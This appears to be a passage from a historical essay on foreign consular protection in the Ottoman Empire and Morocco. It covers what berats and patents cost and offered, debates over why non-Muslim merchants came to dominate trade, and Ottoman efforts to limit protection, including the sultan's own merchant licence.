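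English protection cost about 2,500 to 6,000 kuruş until 1795, when the Black Sea trade opened to foreign shipping and the price rose to 10,000. Kuran sees this as evidence that sellers charged according to what protection was worth to the buyer. A century later, the Russian consul in Trabzon, a Black Sea port, charged an ordinary resident 5 roubles and a "first-class merchant" 700.

### What the holder gained

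The berat reduced the holder's duty on imports from 10 per cent to 3. It also exempted him from the poll tax on non-Muslims and from some other taxes. If another non-Muslim sued him, he could have the case heard in the court of the consul who protected him. European judges gave more weight to written accounts than Ottoman judges did, and they recognised companies that could outlast their founders. For a merchant in banking or insurance, access to a consular court might be worth more than the lower customs duty.

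But he was still the sultan's subject, and the kadı (the judge of the local Islamic court) kept authority over him in several kinds of case.

| Matter | Without a berat | With a berat |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on imports | 10 per cent, including other charges | 3 per cent |
| Poll tax | Owed | Exempt |
| Commercial suit by another non-Muslim | Kadı, or the court of his own religious community | Could claim his consul's court |
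| Commercial suit involving a Muslim | Kadı | Kadı |
| Criminal charge | Islamic court | Islamic court |

The table follows Kuran in assigning the consul any commercial case that did not involve a Muslim. Zwierlein instead says that the kadı was the competent judge when a dispute between a European and any Ottoman subject, even a Christian or a Jew, came to court. Under that rule, a protégé could not be sure of reaching the consular court if the opponent had no foreign protection.

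A holder of foreign protection did not become a full member of the foreign community. Ottoman protégés of the Dutch paid higher consular duties than Dutch merchants did, but they did not have to take the Dutch "national oath", in which a merchant swore that the trading documents he gave the consul were truthful.

### When lower customs duties paid for a berat

A merchant considering a berat could work out how much he would have to import before the lower duty repaid the price:

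imports needed = price ÷ (ordinary rate − protected rate)

Protection cut a merchant's customs duty from 10 to 3 percent, saving him 7 kuruş on every 100 kuruş of imports. At 6,000 kuruş, the highest English price before 1795, he had to import about 85,700 kuruş of goods to recover what he paid. At the 10,000 kuruş charged in 1795, he needed about 142,900. An unskilled worker would have had to save all his earnings for about six centuries to buy 85,700 kuruş of goods, so only a substantial merchant could expect to recover the price through customs savings alone.

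This calculation understates the value of a berat. The holder also avoided the poll tax and could use a second court. If his sons traded under the same berat, their imports helped recover its price too.

Other omissions make buying protection look more profitable than it was. Protégés paid the consul fees on top of the purchase price, and sometimes had to bribe officials. The 10 per cent includes charges that Muslims also paid, and if a protégé still owed some of those, he saved less than 7 per cent. If he saved 5 per cent, he would have needed to import goods worth 120,000 kuruş to recover 6,000, and 200,000 to recover 10,000.

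The calculation also leaves out the time it took to recover the money. A merchant who imported 20,000 kuruş of goods a year, and so saved 1,400, would recover 6,000 kuruş in a little over four years if he used his own money. If he borrowed it at 20 per cent, a rate invented for this example, paying off the loan would take nearly eleven years. On a loan of 10,000 kuruş, the yearly interest of 2,000 would exceed his savings on customs, so he could never repay it from those savings alone. Some merchants who bought at the higher price must have expected to trade on a larger scale, which the opening of the Black Sea made plausible, or have wanted the berat for its other benefits.

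### Several berats and several courts

*The Price of Legal Institutions* (Artunç, 2015) uses primary sources to build a panel of the prices Britain and France charged for berats over time. Artunç found that the prices were high and differed between the two countries, and that some merchants acquired several berats to widen their legal options and switched strategically between courts. These merchants probably did not buy the extra berats for the lower customs duty, because the first one already entitled them to it.

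The difference in price is further evidence that buyers cared about more than customs duties. If British and French berats had offered only the same tax exemptions, merchants would have bought the cheaper one until the other embassy lowered its price. Consuls also differed in how much they could do for a protégé. Kuran notes that a French consul usually had more influence than one from Piedmont, a small Italian state.

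Artunç developed a theory of this behaviour in an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Cihan Artunç is studying legal pluralism in the Ottoman Empire* (2014). In his model, access to an additional legal system has option value, meaning a merchant gains from being able to choose it even if he does not always use it.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen when neither court is better overall. Non-Muslim creditors often sue a merchant for 1,000 kuruş. Half of the suits depend on witnesses and half on written accounts. The kadı finds for the creditor in 80 per cent of the witness suits and 40 per cent of the account suits. The consul's court finds for the creditor in 40 per cent of the witness suits and 80 per cent of the account suits.

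A merchant with access to only one of the courts loses an average of 600 kuruş per suit, whichever court it is. If he can choose after seeing the evidence, he always picks the court where he has a 40 per cent chance of losing, and his average loss falls to 400 kuruş. Access to the second court is therefore worth 200 kuruş per suit to him. A second consul's court would also be worth something if it treated some disputes differently from the first consul's.

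The creditor's expected recovery, however, falls from 600 kuruş to 400. If he foresees this, he will lend less or charge more. In Artunç's model, people invest too little because they are uncertain which court will enforce a contract. A merchant could therefore gain from being able to choose a court but lose because everyone he dealt with could choose too.

LSE's *Semi-colonial institutions and legal plurality in Egypt* (2024) summarises work by Artunç and Mohamed Saleh on why some non-Muslims in nineteenth-century Egypt placed themselves under European law. The two economists conclude that these people wanted legal certainty in their contracts and were not attracted by the efficiency of European law. This is compatible with strategic switching, because a merchant may want to know which court will judge his partner and still be glad to have a choice when someone sues him.

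### Consular patents and foreign passports

The Porte limited the number of berats, so consuls began issuing their own papers, called consular patents. In a patent, a consul declared an Ottoman subject to be under his state's protection, without asking the Porte. Some consuls sold patents and others gave them away. Konan says that a patent had no fixed term, covered the whole family and passed to the holder's heirs. These terms were more generous than a berat's, but a patent had no legal basis in Ottoman law, and its holder could only hope that local officials would respect it.

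Some Ottoman subjects went further and acquired a foreign nationality. Greeks could travel to Athens and easily get a passport through agents there. The British consulate in Trabzon reported in 1848 that Greeks who went to Georgia on business were coming home with Russian passports. It warned that within a few years every Christian in the area would belong to Russia. Britain was a rival of Russia, so the consulate may have been too quick to see a Russian plan in what merchants were doing for convenience.

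Consuls gained fees from the patents they sold and political influence from those they gave away. According to Konan, Russia, Greece and Austria gave them away most often. Free patents presumably made it harder for other embassies to sell berats. A consul who issued patents also had to defend people whom the Porte had never agreed to exempt, and if he failed, his protection would be worth less to everyone else who had it.

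In December 1766 the sultan ordered consuls to stop accepting Ottoman subjects as protégés. The Dutch consul at Izmir, Daniel Jean de Hochepied, said he had taken on no new ones for ten years. He sent the kadı a list of the Dutch community, demanded that nobody arrest the people on it or charge them the poll tax, and offered to pay the tax himself.

De Hochepied also obtained the list of people the Ottomans were questioning. Three of the men on it worked for the Dutch. One collected taxes for the board that supervised Dutch trade in the region, another inspected ships, and the third was employed in the consulate's chancery and treasury. None of them had a berat or a *ferman*, a sultan's decree that could also confirm protection. Four other men had berats, but the list gives no jobs for them. De Hochepied asked his ambassador to get papers for the three employees. The Ottomans did not carry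 out their threat.

Daniel Chaves, a Jewish merchant in Izmir, found that an order from the Dutch government was not enough without Ottoman papers. His grandfather had moved the family firm there from Amsterdam, and the Dutch consuls had always protected the family. In 1758 Chaves, who was born in Izmir, petitioned the States General, the Dutch Republic's central assembly, after running into difficulties over his status. It instructed the consul and ambassador to give him all the rights of a Dutch merchant. But within two years he had bought a berat, which classed him as an Ottoman subject under Dutch protection.

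### Changing protectors

A consul's power to withdraw protection gave him much less hold over a protégé if another consul was ready to take the man in. Competition between consuls raised the value of the protégé's best alternative in the earlier inequality. Merchants in Izmir were willing to change consuls to avoid high fees.

In the 1690s, the grand duke of Tuscany asked the Dutch consul to protect some of his subjects, Portuguese Jews who lived in the city. Dutch merchants objected because they feared losing business from other Jewish traders and from Italy. The consul wanted to accept, partly because he expected the French to protect the Tuscans if he did not.

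In 1694 the deeply indebted grand vizier was said to be planning to expel the Portuguese Jews from the empire. The Dutch ambassador dissuaded him by promising him money, then asked the Tuscans to pay it. When they refused, the consul called them ungrateful and threatened to withdraw his protection, but by September 1695 they had given it up themselves and taken French protection instead. They also had a ruling from the kadı that he would not interfere in a dispute between two foreign nations over protection.

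As foreigners, the Tuscans could switch embassies more easily than an Ottoman subject who had paid thousands of kuruş for a berat. He would have had to pay again to switch, unless he already held berats from both embassies. This gave him a reason to keep his berat, but not to do anything for the embassy that had sold it to him.

Protection became less attractive when a foreign patron asked for something in return. Egyptian Jews in the nineteenth century watched closely what each consul demanded of his protégés, and regarded the French as undemanding. They had doubts about Austro-Hungarian protection after the Habsburgs asked their Jewish protégés to join a military campaign against Italy. Some Egyptian Jews also used foreign protection to stop rabbinical courts from enforcing judgments against them.

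Kuran quotes the historian Leila Fawaz on the merchants of nineteenth-century Beirut, who changed consuls "according to the needs of the moment". When it suited them, they gave up foreign protection altogether and declared themselves Ottoman subjects first and foremost. They usually did this because of a court case and kept it up at least until they had won.

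## Why non-Muslim merchants came to dominate late Ottoman trade

The Beirut merchants who changed consuls when it suited them were nearly all Christians. According to Kuran, six of the 34 local merchants listed as trading with Europe in 1826 had recognisably Muslim names, and by 1848 only three did. Greeks, Armenians and, to a lesser extent, Jews gained a similar lead in other Ottoman ports, although Muslims had remained competitive in commerce until the eighteenth century.

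| Place and date | Merchants counted | Muslims among them | Muslims in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, 1779–81 | Ottoman subjects shipping goods from the port | 64% | About 58% |
| Trabzon, 1884 | Exporters | 3 of 33 | 54% |
| Trabzon, 1884 | Major importers | 10 of 63 | 54% |
| Ottoman Empire, 1912 | Traders important enough for the official yearbooks to name | 15% | 81% |

The merchant figures for Trabzon cover only Turks, and the population figure is for 1891. Of the 18,063 traders in the 1912 yearbooks, 43 per cent were Greek and 23 per cent Armenian.

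These lists cover the larger merchants, and Kuran warns that European reports tended to exaggerate the imbalance. Muslims still dominated trade between town and country in many heavily Muslim regions, much of the coastal trade in small vessels, and trade between some Muslim countries. They also did well in inland towns where few foreigners settled.

Most Greeks, Armenians and Jews were neither merchants nor protégés. The yearbooks list about 12,000 Greek and Armenian traders, in an empire with millions of Greeks and Armenians. The question is why so many of the leading merchants came from these communities, and why this happened when it did.

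### Kuran's argument

Many Ottoman reformers blamed Muslims' contempt for commerce. Later writers added that Islam forbade interest and that military service kept Muslims away from business. Kuran replies that these claims were just as true, or untrue, when Muslims were doing well. Non-Muslims had been exempt from military service since the beginning of Islam, and Muslims had always lent at interest. In seventeenth-century Kayseri, an Anatolian town that was 78 per cent Muslim, Muslims were the lenders in 82 per cent of the credit cases before the Islamic court. If Muslims did look down on commerce in the nineteenth century, it may have been because they were already losing ground in it.

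His own explanation has four premises. The first is that Christians and Jews could choose their law. Islamic rulers let them settle disputes among themselves in their religious courts or take them to the kadı. For centuries this made little difference, because they often chose the kadı. His rulings were easier to enforce, and a contract made under another law was insecure, since either side could take the dispute to him later. Heirs also went to the kadı. A Jewish woman with brothers had no share in her father's estate under Jewish law if he left no will, but Islamic law gave her one. Religious leaders adapted their rules to keep families out of the kadı's court, so people of all faiths did business in much the same way.

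Kuran's second premise is that commercial law in Western Europe then improved, while Islamic law on business organisation did not. Islamic law reserved at least two-thirds of an estate for specified relatives, so a successful merchant's capital was usually divided when he died. Merchants kept their partnerships small and short, and had little reason to develop more complex ones. Kuran imagines a Frenchman and a Muslim Arab trading between Egypt and France in the early eighteenth century. The Frenchman could insure his cargo, borrow from institutions that pooled thousands of people's savings, and sue a company in a court that recognised companies. The Arab had to hold cash to cover losses and borrow from individuals at higher rates.

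The third premise is that foreign protection gave Christians and Jews access to this improved law. They began to form merchant houses, which were partnerships of indefinite length that could change members without dissolving. European banks and insurance companies hired most of their local agents from among protégés, which reduced the companies' dealings with Islamic courts.

The last premise is that Muslims had no such choice. A Muslim who took a case to a non-Muslim court risked a charge of apostasy, and consuls were reluctant to protect Muslims for fear of angering religious authorities and rulers. Muslims therefore had to wait for the state to reform commercial law for everyone, which it began to do only in the mid-nineteenth century. The rule that gave Islamic courts control of Muslims' affairs was supposed to benefit Muslims but ended up putting them at a disadvantage.

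Kuran later extended the argument in *The Long Divergence* (2011) to explain why the whole region fell behind Europe. Malik, in *Was the Middle East's economic descent a legal or political failure?*, objects that Ottoman rulers set Islamic law aside when they wanted to. They governed most farmland under the sultan's own law, so Islamic inheritance rules did not apply to it. They also tolerated religious endowments that lent money for a fixed charge very close to interest. Malik concludes that commercial law stayed as it was because merchants had little political influence, and that Islamic law was at best an immediate cause of the region's decline. Malik's argument may well explain why reform came late. But until reform came, only non-Muslims could opt out of Islamic law, and that difference is enough for Kuran's explanation of the gap between them and Muslims.

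The historian Roger Owen, who reviewed the same book for MERIP, a Middle East research organisation, thinks Kuran has cause and effect backwards. Kuran treats foreign interference as a result of the region's economic weakness. Owen argues that the unequal power of the European states caused much of that weakness, above all through the privileges they obtained for foreign merchants and protégés. He adds that many of the supposedly Islamic handicaps also existed in places without Islamic law, such as China. Chinese merchants nevertheless drove British importers out of Hankow, so a lack of European company law did not always prevent local merchants from competing. Kuran could answer that these merchants faced no Chinese rivals with better access to European courts.

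### A test on the Egyptian censuses

If Kuran is right about why people wanted protection, non-Muslim merchants should have sought it in large numbers and preferred protection from the countries with the best commercial law. Artunç and Saleh (2023), in *The Demand for Extraterritoriality*, tested both predictions on Egypt's censuses of 1848 and 1868. Their samples of about 80,000 people from each census included 8 to 12 per cent of the population of Cairo and Alexandria. They added one in four of Cairo's non-Muslim households, and analysed 4,532 non-Muslim, non-European men aged 15 or over in the two cities.

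The census takers usually recorded only a protégé's name and address, with a note of his consulate, and they wrote the same note for Europeans. Artunç and Saleh separated the two groups by place of origin or ethnicity where they could, and otherwise by name. They left out men with names such as Musa or Youssef, which could be local or European, so their count may be slightly low.

The 1848 sample includes 103 protégés and the 1868 sample includes 196. These counts imply totals of 601 and 989, or 7 and 8 per cent of the local non-Muslim men in the two cities. Almost no protégés lived elsewhere in Egypt.

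Protection was much more common in some communities than in others. About 18 per cent of Jewish men had it, and 12 per cent of Armenians, Greeks and Levantine Christians taken together. Hardly any Copts did, although they made up 55 per cent of the non-Muslims in Cairo and Alexandria. Artunç and Saleh attribute this mainly to occupation, because many Copts were minor officials or craftsmen, who had less use for a consul.

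In the 1848 census, 53 per cent of protégés worked in trade or finance, compared with 29 per cent of other non-Muslims. This suggests that only about one in eight non-Muslims in trade and finance had protection, though the census gives an occupation for just 107 of the 299 protégés. The others may not have needed protection to use European law, because the Merchant Courts, which the Egyptian government opened in Alexandria in 1845 and in Cairo in 1846, applied French law to local people. But the courts can't fully explain why so few had protection in 1848, since most of the protégés in the census had probably obtained it before the courts opened.

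Protégés did not flock to the countries with the most liberal company law either. In 1857 Britain made it easy to form a company, but its share of Egypt's protégés rose only from 8 per cent in 1848 to 9 per cent in 1868. Spain's share rose from 1 to 17 per cent, although starting a Spanish company then required official authorisation. Artunç and Saleh think Spain was recruiting local Jews to help expand its trade. Company law may be an imperfect test, because many protégés were craftsmen or small traders who would never have founded a company.

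### Settling which court would decide

Artunç and Saleh think protégés wanted the legal certainty of knowing in advance which law would govern a contract. Until the Mixed Courts replaced the consular system in 1875, a claimant had to sue a foreigner in the foreigner's own consular court, and Egypt had more than 15 such jurisdictions. An Egyptian who won a case against a Frenchman might face an appeal in Aix, in southern France. The Suez Canal Company once tried to take action against an organisation based on the company's property in Port Said. The organisation kept appointing new representatives of different nationalities, which moved the case from one consulate to another until the company had to give up.

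An Egyptian merchant who became a French protégé came under the same court as his French partner. Each could then lend to the other with less fear that the borrower would escape to a friendlier judge, regardless of the quality of French law. If merchants sought protection for this reason, those who made contracts with Europeans should have been the most likely to seek it, and they should have sought it from their partners' consuls.

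The censuses do not record contracts, so Artunç and Saleh instead calculated the share of Europeans in each man's occupation and among the people living within 250 metres of him. Men were 43 per cent more likely to be protégés, from a base of 3 per cent, if the European share of their occupation was 5 percentage points higher, a typical difference. They were 51 per cent more likely, from a base of 7 per cent, if the European share of their neighbours was 3 points higher, also a typical difference.

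Europeans may have moved to streets where protégés already lived. To reduce this problem, Artunç and Saleh used where each nationality had lived and worked in 1848, and how many had arrived since, to predict where Europeans would be in 1868. By this estimate, the same difference in colleagues at least doubled a man's chance of being a protégé, and the difference in neighbours raised it by 75 per cent.

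The result for colleagues is more convincing than the one for neighbours because it holds among Jews and non-Coptic Christians alone. When Artunç and Saleh leave out the Copts, their second estimate for neighbours becomes too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so part of the neighbour effect may come from Copts living in different areas.

Artunç and Saleh acknowledge that European neighbours might have spread the word that European courts were better, which would fit Kuran's explanation as well as theirs. They also cannot rule out that merchants wanted a consul's support in local courts. Their evidence on the choice of consul is weak. Men with more Austrian, British or French neighbours seem to have been more likely to choose that country's protection, but the sample was too small to show whether colleagues had the same effect.

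Protection was also a less reliable commitment than this theory requires, because a protégé was still an Ottoman subject and could take a case to an Ottoman court with his consul's support. A merchant who held several berats would have been an even riskier partner.

Protection could have mattered a great deal in the largest businesses even if few non-Muslims had it. *The Price of Legal Institutions* concludes that by the early 1800s berat holders had driven other groups out of trade between Europe and the Ottoman Empire. Artunç and Saleh infer that Egypt's protégés were mostly middle class, partly because 18 per cent of them had servants or slaves, compared with 24 per cent of other non-Muslims. But the census takers did not list the other members of households headed by protégés, so they may have missed some servants.

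### How many protégés were there?

The Egyptian totals are far smaller than the numbers historians have often cited for the empire.

| Source of the figure | Who was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kuran | Ottoman subjects under Austrian protection in the late eighteenth century, with their families | 200,000 |
| Kuran | People under Russian protection by 1808, mostly Greeks, with their families | 120,000 |
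| Artunç, cited by Artunç and Saleh | Protégés in the late eighteenth century, outside Egypt and North Africa | 1,700 |
| Artunç and Saleh | Protégés aged 15 or over in Cairo and Alexandria, 1868, men only | 989 |

Counting families explains only a little of the difference. Even if each of Artunç's 1,700 protégés had a household of ten, they would total only 17,000 people. The type of document counted also matters. The tables in van den Boogert's *The Capitulations and the Ottoman Legal System* (2005) count berats in circulation, including French, British and Dutch ones in Istanbul, Izmir and Aleppo. These counts leave out anyone who had only a consular patent, and a single berat could protect several people.

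Artunç and Saleh believe the largest totals rest on a misunderstanding. Treaties allowed some European states to speak up for Ottoman Christians' religious freedom, and later writers took this to mean that whole communities were protégés. Artunç and Saleh trace one figure of about 200,000 to an 1899 French book by Francis Rey, who was writing about Moldavia and Wallachia, where Russia handed out letters of protection because it hoped to annex the two provinces. This does not refute Kuran's figure of 200,000, which is for people under Austrian protection and comes from a different historian. But if most of the people in these totals lived in border provinces, we can learn little from them about merchants in Izmir or Aleppo. Even together, the Austrian and Russian figures amount to only about 1 per cent of the empire's 30 million people.

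Later figures may also be high because, by 1882, an Ottoman subject could acquire a foreign nationality outright, which a count of berats would not show. That year, 112,000 of the 237,000 residents of Galata, Istanbul's main commercial district, were "foreign subjects", and Kuran says most of them were natives.

### Networks, minorities and diplomatic pressure

Some non-Muslim merchants had useful contacts abroad. Merchants from the Ottoman minorities had settled in Trieste, Vienna and Amsterdam, and Jews in Baghdad came to control much of the city's foreign trade with help from Jewish merchants in other countries. Relatives abroad could supply credit and news of prices, and could punish a cheat without going to court. Kuran agrees that networks mattered, but argues that they became so profitable only because they gave access to Western banks, insurers and courts. The Egyptian censuses are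 not enough to test this argument, since a merchant with European neighbours could gain both contacts and contracts. They are, however, evidence against the idea that protection was simply a requirement for trading with the protecting country. Britain's share of Egypt's foreign trade rose from 24 per cent in 1843 to 64 per cent in 1868, yet relatively few protégés were under British protection.

Middleman-minority theory is an attempt to explain why certain ethnic or religious minorities specialise in trade and moneylending in many countries. In the sociologist Edna Bonacich's 1973 version, migrants who expect to go home choose businesses they can easily sell, and rely on one another for labour and credit. This version fits Ottoman Greeks and Armenians poorly, because most were not migrants. In a looser version, people who are shut out of government go into business instead, and stick together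 because others discriminate against them.

Kuran objects that Kurds and Shiites were minorities too, and did worse than Muslims in general. The Kurds are a weak counterexample, since most were Sunni Muslims and their religion did not bar them from office. The Copts are a better one, since they were a non-Muslim minority whose men often worked in government offices or as craftsmen. The theory also explains the timing poorly, because discrimination against non-Muslims was much older than their commercial success. But it may help explain why they were well placed to benefit when trade with Europe grew. Even before the late eighteenth century, most brokers between Western and local traders were non-Muslims.

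Other historians put more weight on diplomatic pressure. Edhem Eldem, whom Kuran quotes, attributes Western traders' eighteenth-century advantages to diplomacy and the capitulations, not to real economic dominance. A protégé might likewise have prospered because his consul got him a lower customs duty and local officials were afraid to offend the consul. Kuran asks why Western Christians would have favoured Eastern Christians, whose doctrines they often rejected, or Jews, whom they persecuted at home. One answer is that consuls sold protection and these were the customers they could safely accept.

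Protégés eventually took business from Europeans. By 1911, only 3 per cent of Istanbul's registered merchants were identifiably French, German or British. Diplomatic pressure could still have contributed to the protégés' success, because a protégé could have the same consul's support as a European and know the local languages and customs better.

Kuran's comparison of cities has a similar problem. Damascus had no European consuls in the early nineteenth century, and in 1840 the British writer John Bowring reported that its Christian trading houses were poorer than the Muslim and Jewish ones. In Aleppo, which had consuls, all the richest merchants were Christians. But a consul brought a court, lower duties and diplomatic support together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

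Comparing different kinds of business helps show whether lower duties or access to consular courts mattered more. Lower duties would have helped importers most, while banks and insurers, which depend on enforcing contracts, would have gained more from the courts. Non-Muslims had a large lead in importing, but an even larger one in finance and insurance. As late as 1922, no insurance company in Istanbul had a Muslim founder or manager. This favours Kuran's view that law mattered, although foreign companies that recruited through their own networks could have produced much the same result.

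## How the Ottoman Empire and Morocco tried to limit foreign protection

A merchant under a consul's protection paid his own ruler less tax, and an official who mistreated him might have to answer to an ambassador. The Ottoman government tried to limit this protection mostly by checking who held foreign papers and cancelling those it considered improper. From 1802 it also competed with the embassies by selling its own licence. The sultan of Morocco mainly asked the foreign powers for a treaty.

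### Checking the registers

The Porte could control berats fairly well because it issued them and kept a register. In 1758 it surveyed the holders, decided that some cities had too many, and told its clerks not to reissue vacant berats until the number had fallen. *The Sultan's Entrepreneurs, the Entrepreneurs' Sultan* (Kaymakcı 2013), citing van den Boogert, reports that the order affected 41 of the 218 berats in circulation. In 1786 the Porte told the embassies that berats were for real interpreters, not for moneylenders, goldsmiths or shopkeepers. The ambassadors did not address this complaint and replied that they had kept within their quotas.

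A survey in 1793–94 counted 247 berat holders, so most of the 1,500 dragomans reported at Aleppo either did not exist or had no berat. Van den Boogert concludes that the system was still under control at the end of the eighteenth century. That may be true of berats, but a register of berats did not help the Ottomans control people whose only document was a patent from a consul.

War made it easier for the Porte to restrict foreign protection. After Napoleon invaded Egypt in 1798, the Porte imprisoned the French ambassador and cancelled the berats of Ottoman subjects under French protection. These measures lasted until 1802, according to Cantemir's *Müste'menlerden Mültecilere Ahidnâmeliler (Beratlılar, Patenteliler, Mahmiler)* (2020).

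The most thorough peacetime campaign came in 1806. In March the Porte warned the embassies that it would stop honouring the privileges of interpreters who did any other work. It also ordered berat holders living outside the city where they were registered to return or give up their berats, and it struck dozens of names from the registers.

*Beratlı Tüccar'dan Avrupa Tüccarı'na Selanik'te "Nizâm-ı Raiyyet" Arayışı* (Çakılcı 2022) follows the campaign in the port of Salonica. The inspectors had a list of 75 dragomans and servants attached to 11 countries' consulates. Of these, 35 had died or left the city, 22 agreed to become ordinary subjects again, some of them under pressure, and 18 kept their protection. The fall from 75 to 18 overstates the effect on the consulates' own staff, since nearly half the names on the list were out of date. The inspectors also found 45 people in Salonica whose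 papers were for other cities, and confiscated the papers. Including them, 85 protected people were living in Salonica, and 67 of them lost their protection. This suggests that the government had more control over the consuls than has been supposed.

The same methods worked less well against a great power. That June, the Porte tried to withdraw Greek shipowners' Russian papers but had to back down.

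The Porte also obtained promises from the powers. Konan reports that France gave up granting berats in 1806, and that Britain agreed in an 1809 treaty not to give berats or patents to non-Muslim merchants. Foreign states still kept distributing such papers. The Porte later put similar bans into its treaties with the United States, Tuscany, Belgium, Portugal and Brazil.

### The rules of 1863 and the nationality law

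In 1852 the Porte announced that it would recognise foreign protection only for Ottoman subjects who worked for an embassy or consulate. In 1860 it gave Ottoman subjects who took a foreign nationality three months to leave the country, and said they would lose any inheritance from Ottoman relatives. This led to a commission to discuss the problem, and in August 1863 the Porte published rules on consular staff.

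The rules allowed a consulate-general, or a consulate in a provincial capital, up to four privileged local interpreters and guards. Lesser consulates could have three and vice-consulates two. An embassy that wanted more had to agree the number with the Porte. Protection lasted only as long as the job and did not cover relatives.

However, the rules did not apply to anyone who already had protection, and Konan says that their heirs could still inherit it. The Porte had therefore restricted new protection without reducing the number of people already protected. People who could no longer get a consular post looked for a foreign passport instead. Konan cites the writer Engelhardt's claim that 300,000 people in the empire called themselves Greek nationals and that half of them had Ottoman parents. Other large totals for protégés have turned out to be unreliable, and this one may be too.

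The Porte responded to the passports with the nationality law of January 1869. Ottoman subjects now needed permission to take another nationality, and the Ottoman government treated any nationality taken without it as void. Several powers eventually cooperated. Germany, Italy and Russia said they would not protect people in the empire who had changed nationality without permission, and France stopped accepting such people as citizens. Britain kept its existing protégés on certain conditions but took no new ones in Syria and Palestine. The United States was less cooperative, and thousands of Ottoman subjects with American nationality continued to claim foreigners' privileges.

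Konan concludes that Ottoman measures worked only as far as the foreign states allowed. In 1882, 13 years after the law, many Ottoman natives in Galata still counted as foreign subjects, which supports her conclusion. Salonica in 1806 is an exception, but the inspectors there dealt with only a few dozen merchants, many of whom had broken the terms of their berats.

### The sultan's own licence

Sultan Selim III had meanwhile tried to make foreign protection unnecessary. In 1802 he created a class of licensed non-Muslim merchants, the *Avrupa tüccarı* or "merchants of Europe". The founding document acknowledged that Ottoman subjects had been turning to foreign states because they wanted to trade freely and safely and feared that the treasury would seize their property when they died.

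A new merchant paid 1,500 kuruş for the sultan's licence and, from 1805, another 500 to the customs office. The Dutch were charging 4,500 kuruş for a berat at about this time. If each document saved him 7 kuruş in customs duty on every 100 kuruş of imports, he could recover the 2,000 kuruş he paid for the sultan's licence by importing about 28,600 kuruş of goods. To recover the price of the Dutch berat, he would have to import about 64,300 kuruş of goods.

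The licence copied many of the privileges of a foreign berat. The holder paid duty at foreigners' rates, could travel and dress as consular dragomans did, and could name two servants to share his privileges. Officials were not to interfere with his estate. He and his fellow merchants elected representatives who settled disputes among them by commercial custom, and a panel drawn from both sides heard disputes with foreigners. Kaymakcı thinks these panels were meant to match the arbitration that merchants could already get through a consul.

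If a dispute with another Ottoman subject involved more than 4,000 *akçe*, the case went to the grand vizier's audience hall in Istanbul. The threshold was only about 33 kuruş, so almost any commercial dispute qualified. Few provincial merchants probably wanted to travel to the capital over such a sum, but the threat of a hearing there was useful against a debtor.

Unlike a foreign berat, the licence kept its holder on the tax rolls. He paid a poll tax of 20 kuruş a year when the highest ordinary rate was 12. By the mid-1830s he paid 68, while the richest ordinary subjects paid 60. The sultan did not want tax collectors to use their privileges against their neighbours, so he also barred licence holders from serving as headmen of Christian communities unless the people asked for one and nobody else was suitable.

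| | Merchants | Servants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 153 | 255 | 408 |
| 1836 | 522 | 865 | 1,387 |

By 1836 the sultan had more than twice as many licensed merchants as there had been holders of foreign berats in 1793–94. Only about a quarter lived in Istanbul and its suburbs. The others were in Cyprus and in towns such as Edirne, Bursa, Plovdiv and Izmir.

Kuran thinks the merchants of Europe did moderately well because they had relatives who could do business under European law. Kaymakcı found nothing in the Ottoman archives to support this and attributes their success to the licence itself. But a merchant petitioning the Porte about an unpaid debt would have had little reason to mention such relatives, so their absence from the archives is weak evidence against Kuran's explanation. In 1837 the French ambassador complained that state monopolies and export bans had put nearly all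 the export trade into the hands of a few favoured licence holders. If he was right, some of them owed their success to the government's restrictions on everyone else.

The licence also went to people who were probably not the international merchants it was meant for. In 1834 Eci Anesti of Konya, an inland town in Anatolia, obtained one as a merchant in the trade of Iran, India and Europe. Kaymakcı later found him in the records as financier to the provincial governor's treasury. He lost the licence over corruption charges and then got it back.

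### Who took it up in Salonica

In Salonica, the inspections of 1806 and the new licence together moved at least two men from consular service to the sultan's licence. Yakomi Paico, whose family had served consuls as dragomans since early in the eighteenth century, gave up his post that year and took the licence instead. In 1815 he was the only merchant of Europe in the city. Avram Karasu, a Jewish merchant, gave up his post with the Spanish consul in the same inspection and later became a merchant of Europe too.

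The Greek revolt of 1821 changed who wanted the licence. The Ottoman authorities executed one licensed merchant, Plato, that year and confiscated the property of others they linked to the revolt. The licence had promised that officials would leave a merchant's estate alone, but the state that issued it was now seizing estates, and a foreign consul could at least protest. Çakılcı finds that Salonica's Greeks then turned away from the licence, and many looked for foreign patents. A count in 1830 lists only two Greek licence holders and at least 11 Jewish ones. By 1839 there were six Greeks and 12 Jews.

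Some of the Jewish licence holders prospered. Behor Francis represented his community on the city's new assembly and left more than 1.5 million kuruş when he died in 1861. Çakılcı credits the licence with strengthening the position of Salonica's Jewish merchants, although those who could afford its 2,000 kuruş fee were already fairly well off.

Muslim merchants complained that they had no equivalent, and around 1810 the sultan created a similar licence for them. Its holders were called the *Hayriye tüccarı*, or "auspicious merchants". Kuran says the licence did little to raise the Muslim share of trade. One reason may be that it did not give them access to a consul's court.

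The Porte was still selling the licence to non-Muslims in the late 1850s, with 86 sales in three years, but the licence's privileges faded in the 1860s as the state set up commercial courts and a commercial code for everyone. The licence had not ended foreign protection, but unlike the inspections, it gave merchants a reason to remain the sultan's subjects.

### Semsars and farming partners in Morocco

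Morocco had never been part of the Ottoman Empire, but foreign consuls there had similar privileges. A treaty with Britain in 1856 set out consuls' rights and capped customs duties at 10 per cent. Spain obtained its own terms after defeating Morocco in 1860, and an agreement with France in 1863 defined which Moroccans a foreigner could protect.

Besides consular staff, the most important protected group was the *semsars*, commercial agents who bought wool, grain and hides inland for foreign merchants. The agreement of 1863 let each wholesale trading house protect two semsars, or two in each port if it had branches in several, and nothing limited the number of houses. As in the Ottoman Empire, some of the jobs existed only on paper, and a rich farmer could pay a merchant to name him as a semsar without ever buying goods for the merchant.

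Foreigners also went into partnership with Moroccan farmers. The foreigner put up money, seed or animals, the Moroccan looked after the crop or the herd, and they shared the proceeds. A farming partner did not have a semsar's full protection, but if an official seized cattle that he half owned with a Frenchman, the consul would demand compensation.

Protection usually extended to the household, so the sultan's governors lost whole families of taxpayers, often the richest in the district. Suppose a governor has to raise 10,000 coins from 100 households, and the ten richest pay 4,000 of them. If those ten find protectors, he must either send the sultan 4,000 less or raise the average payment of the other 90 from about 67 coins to 111. Higher payments would give the next richest families a stronger reason to look for a foreign partner.

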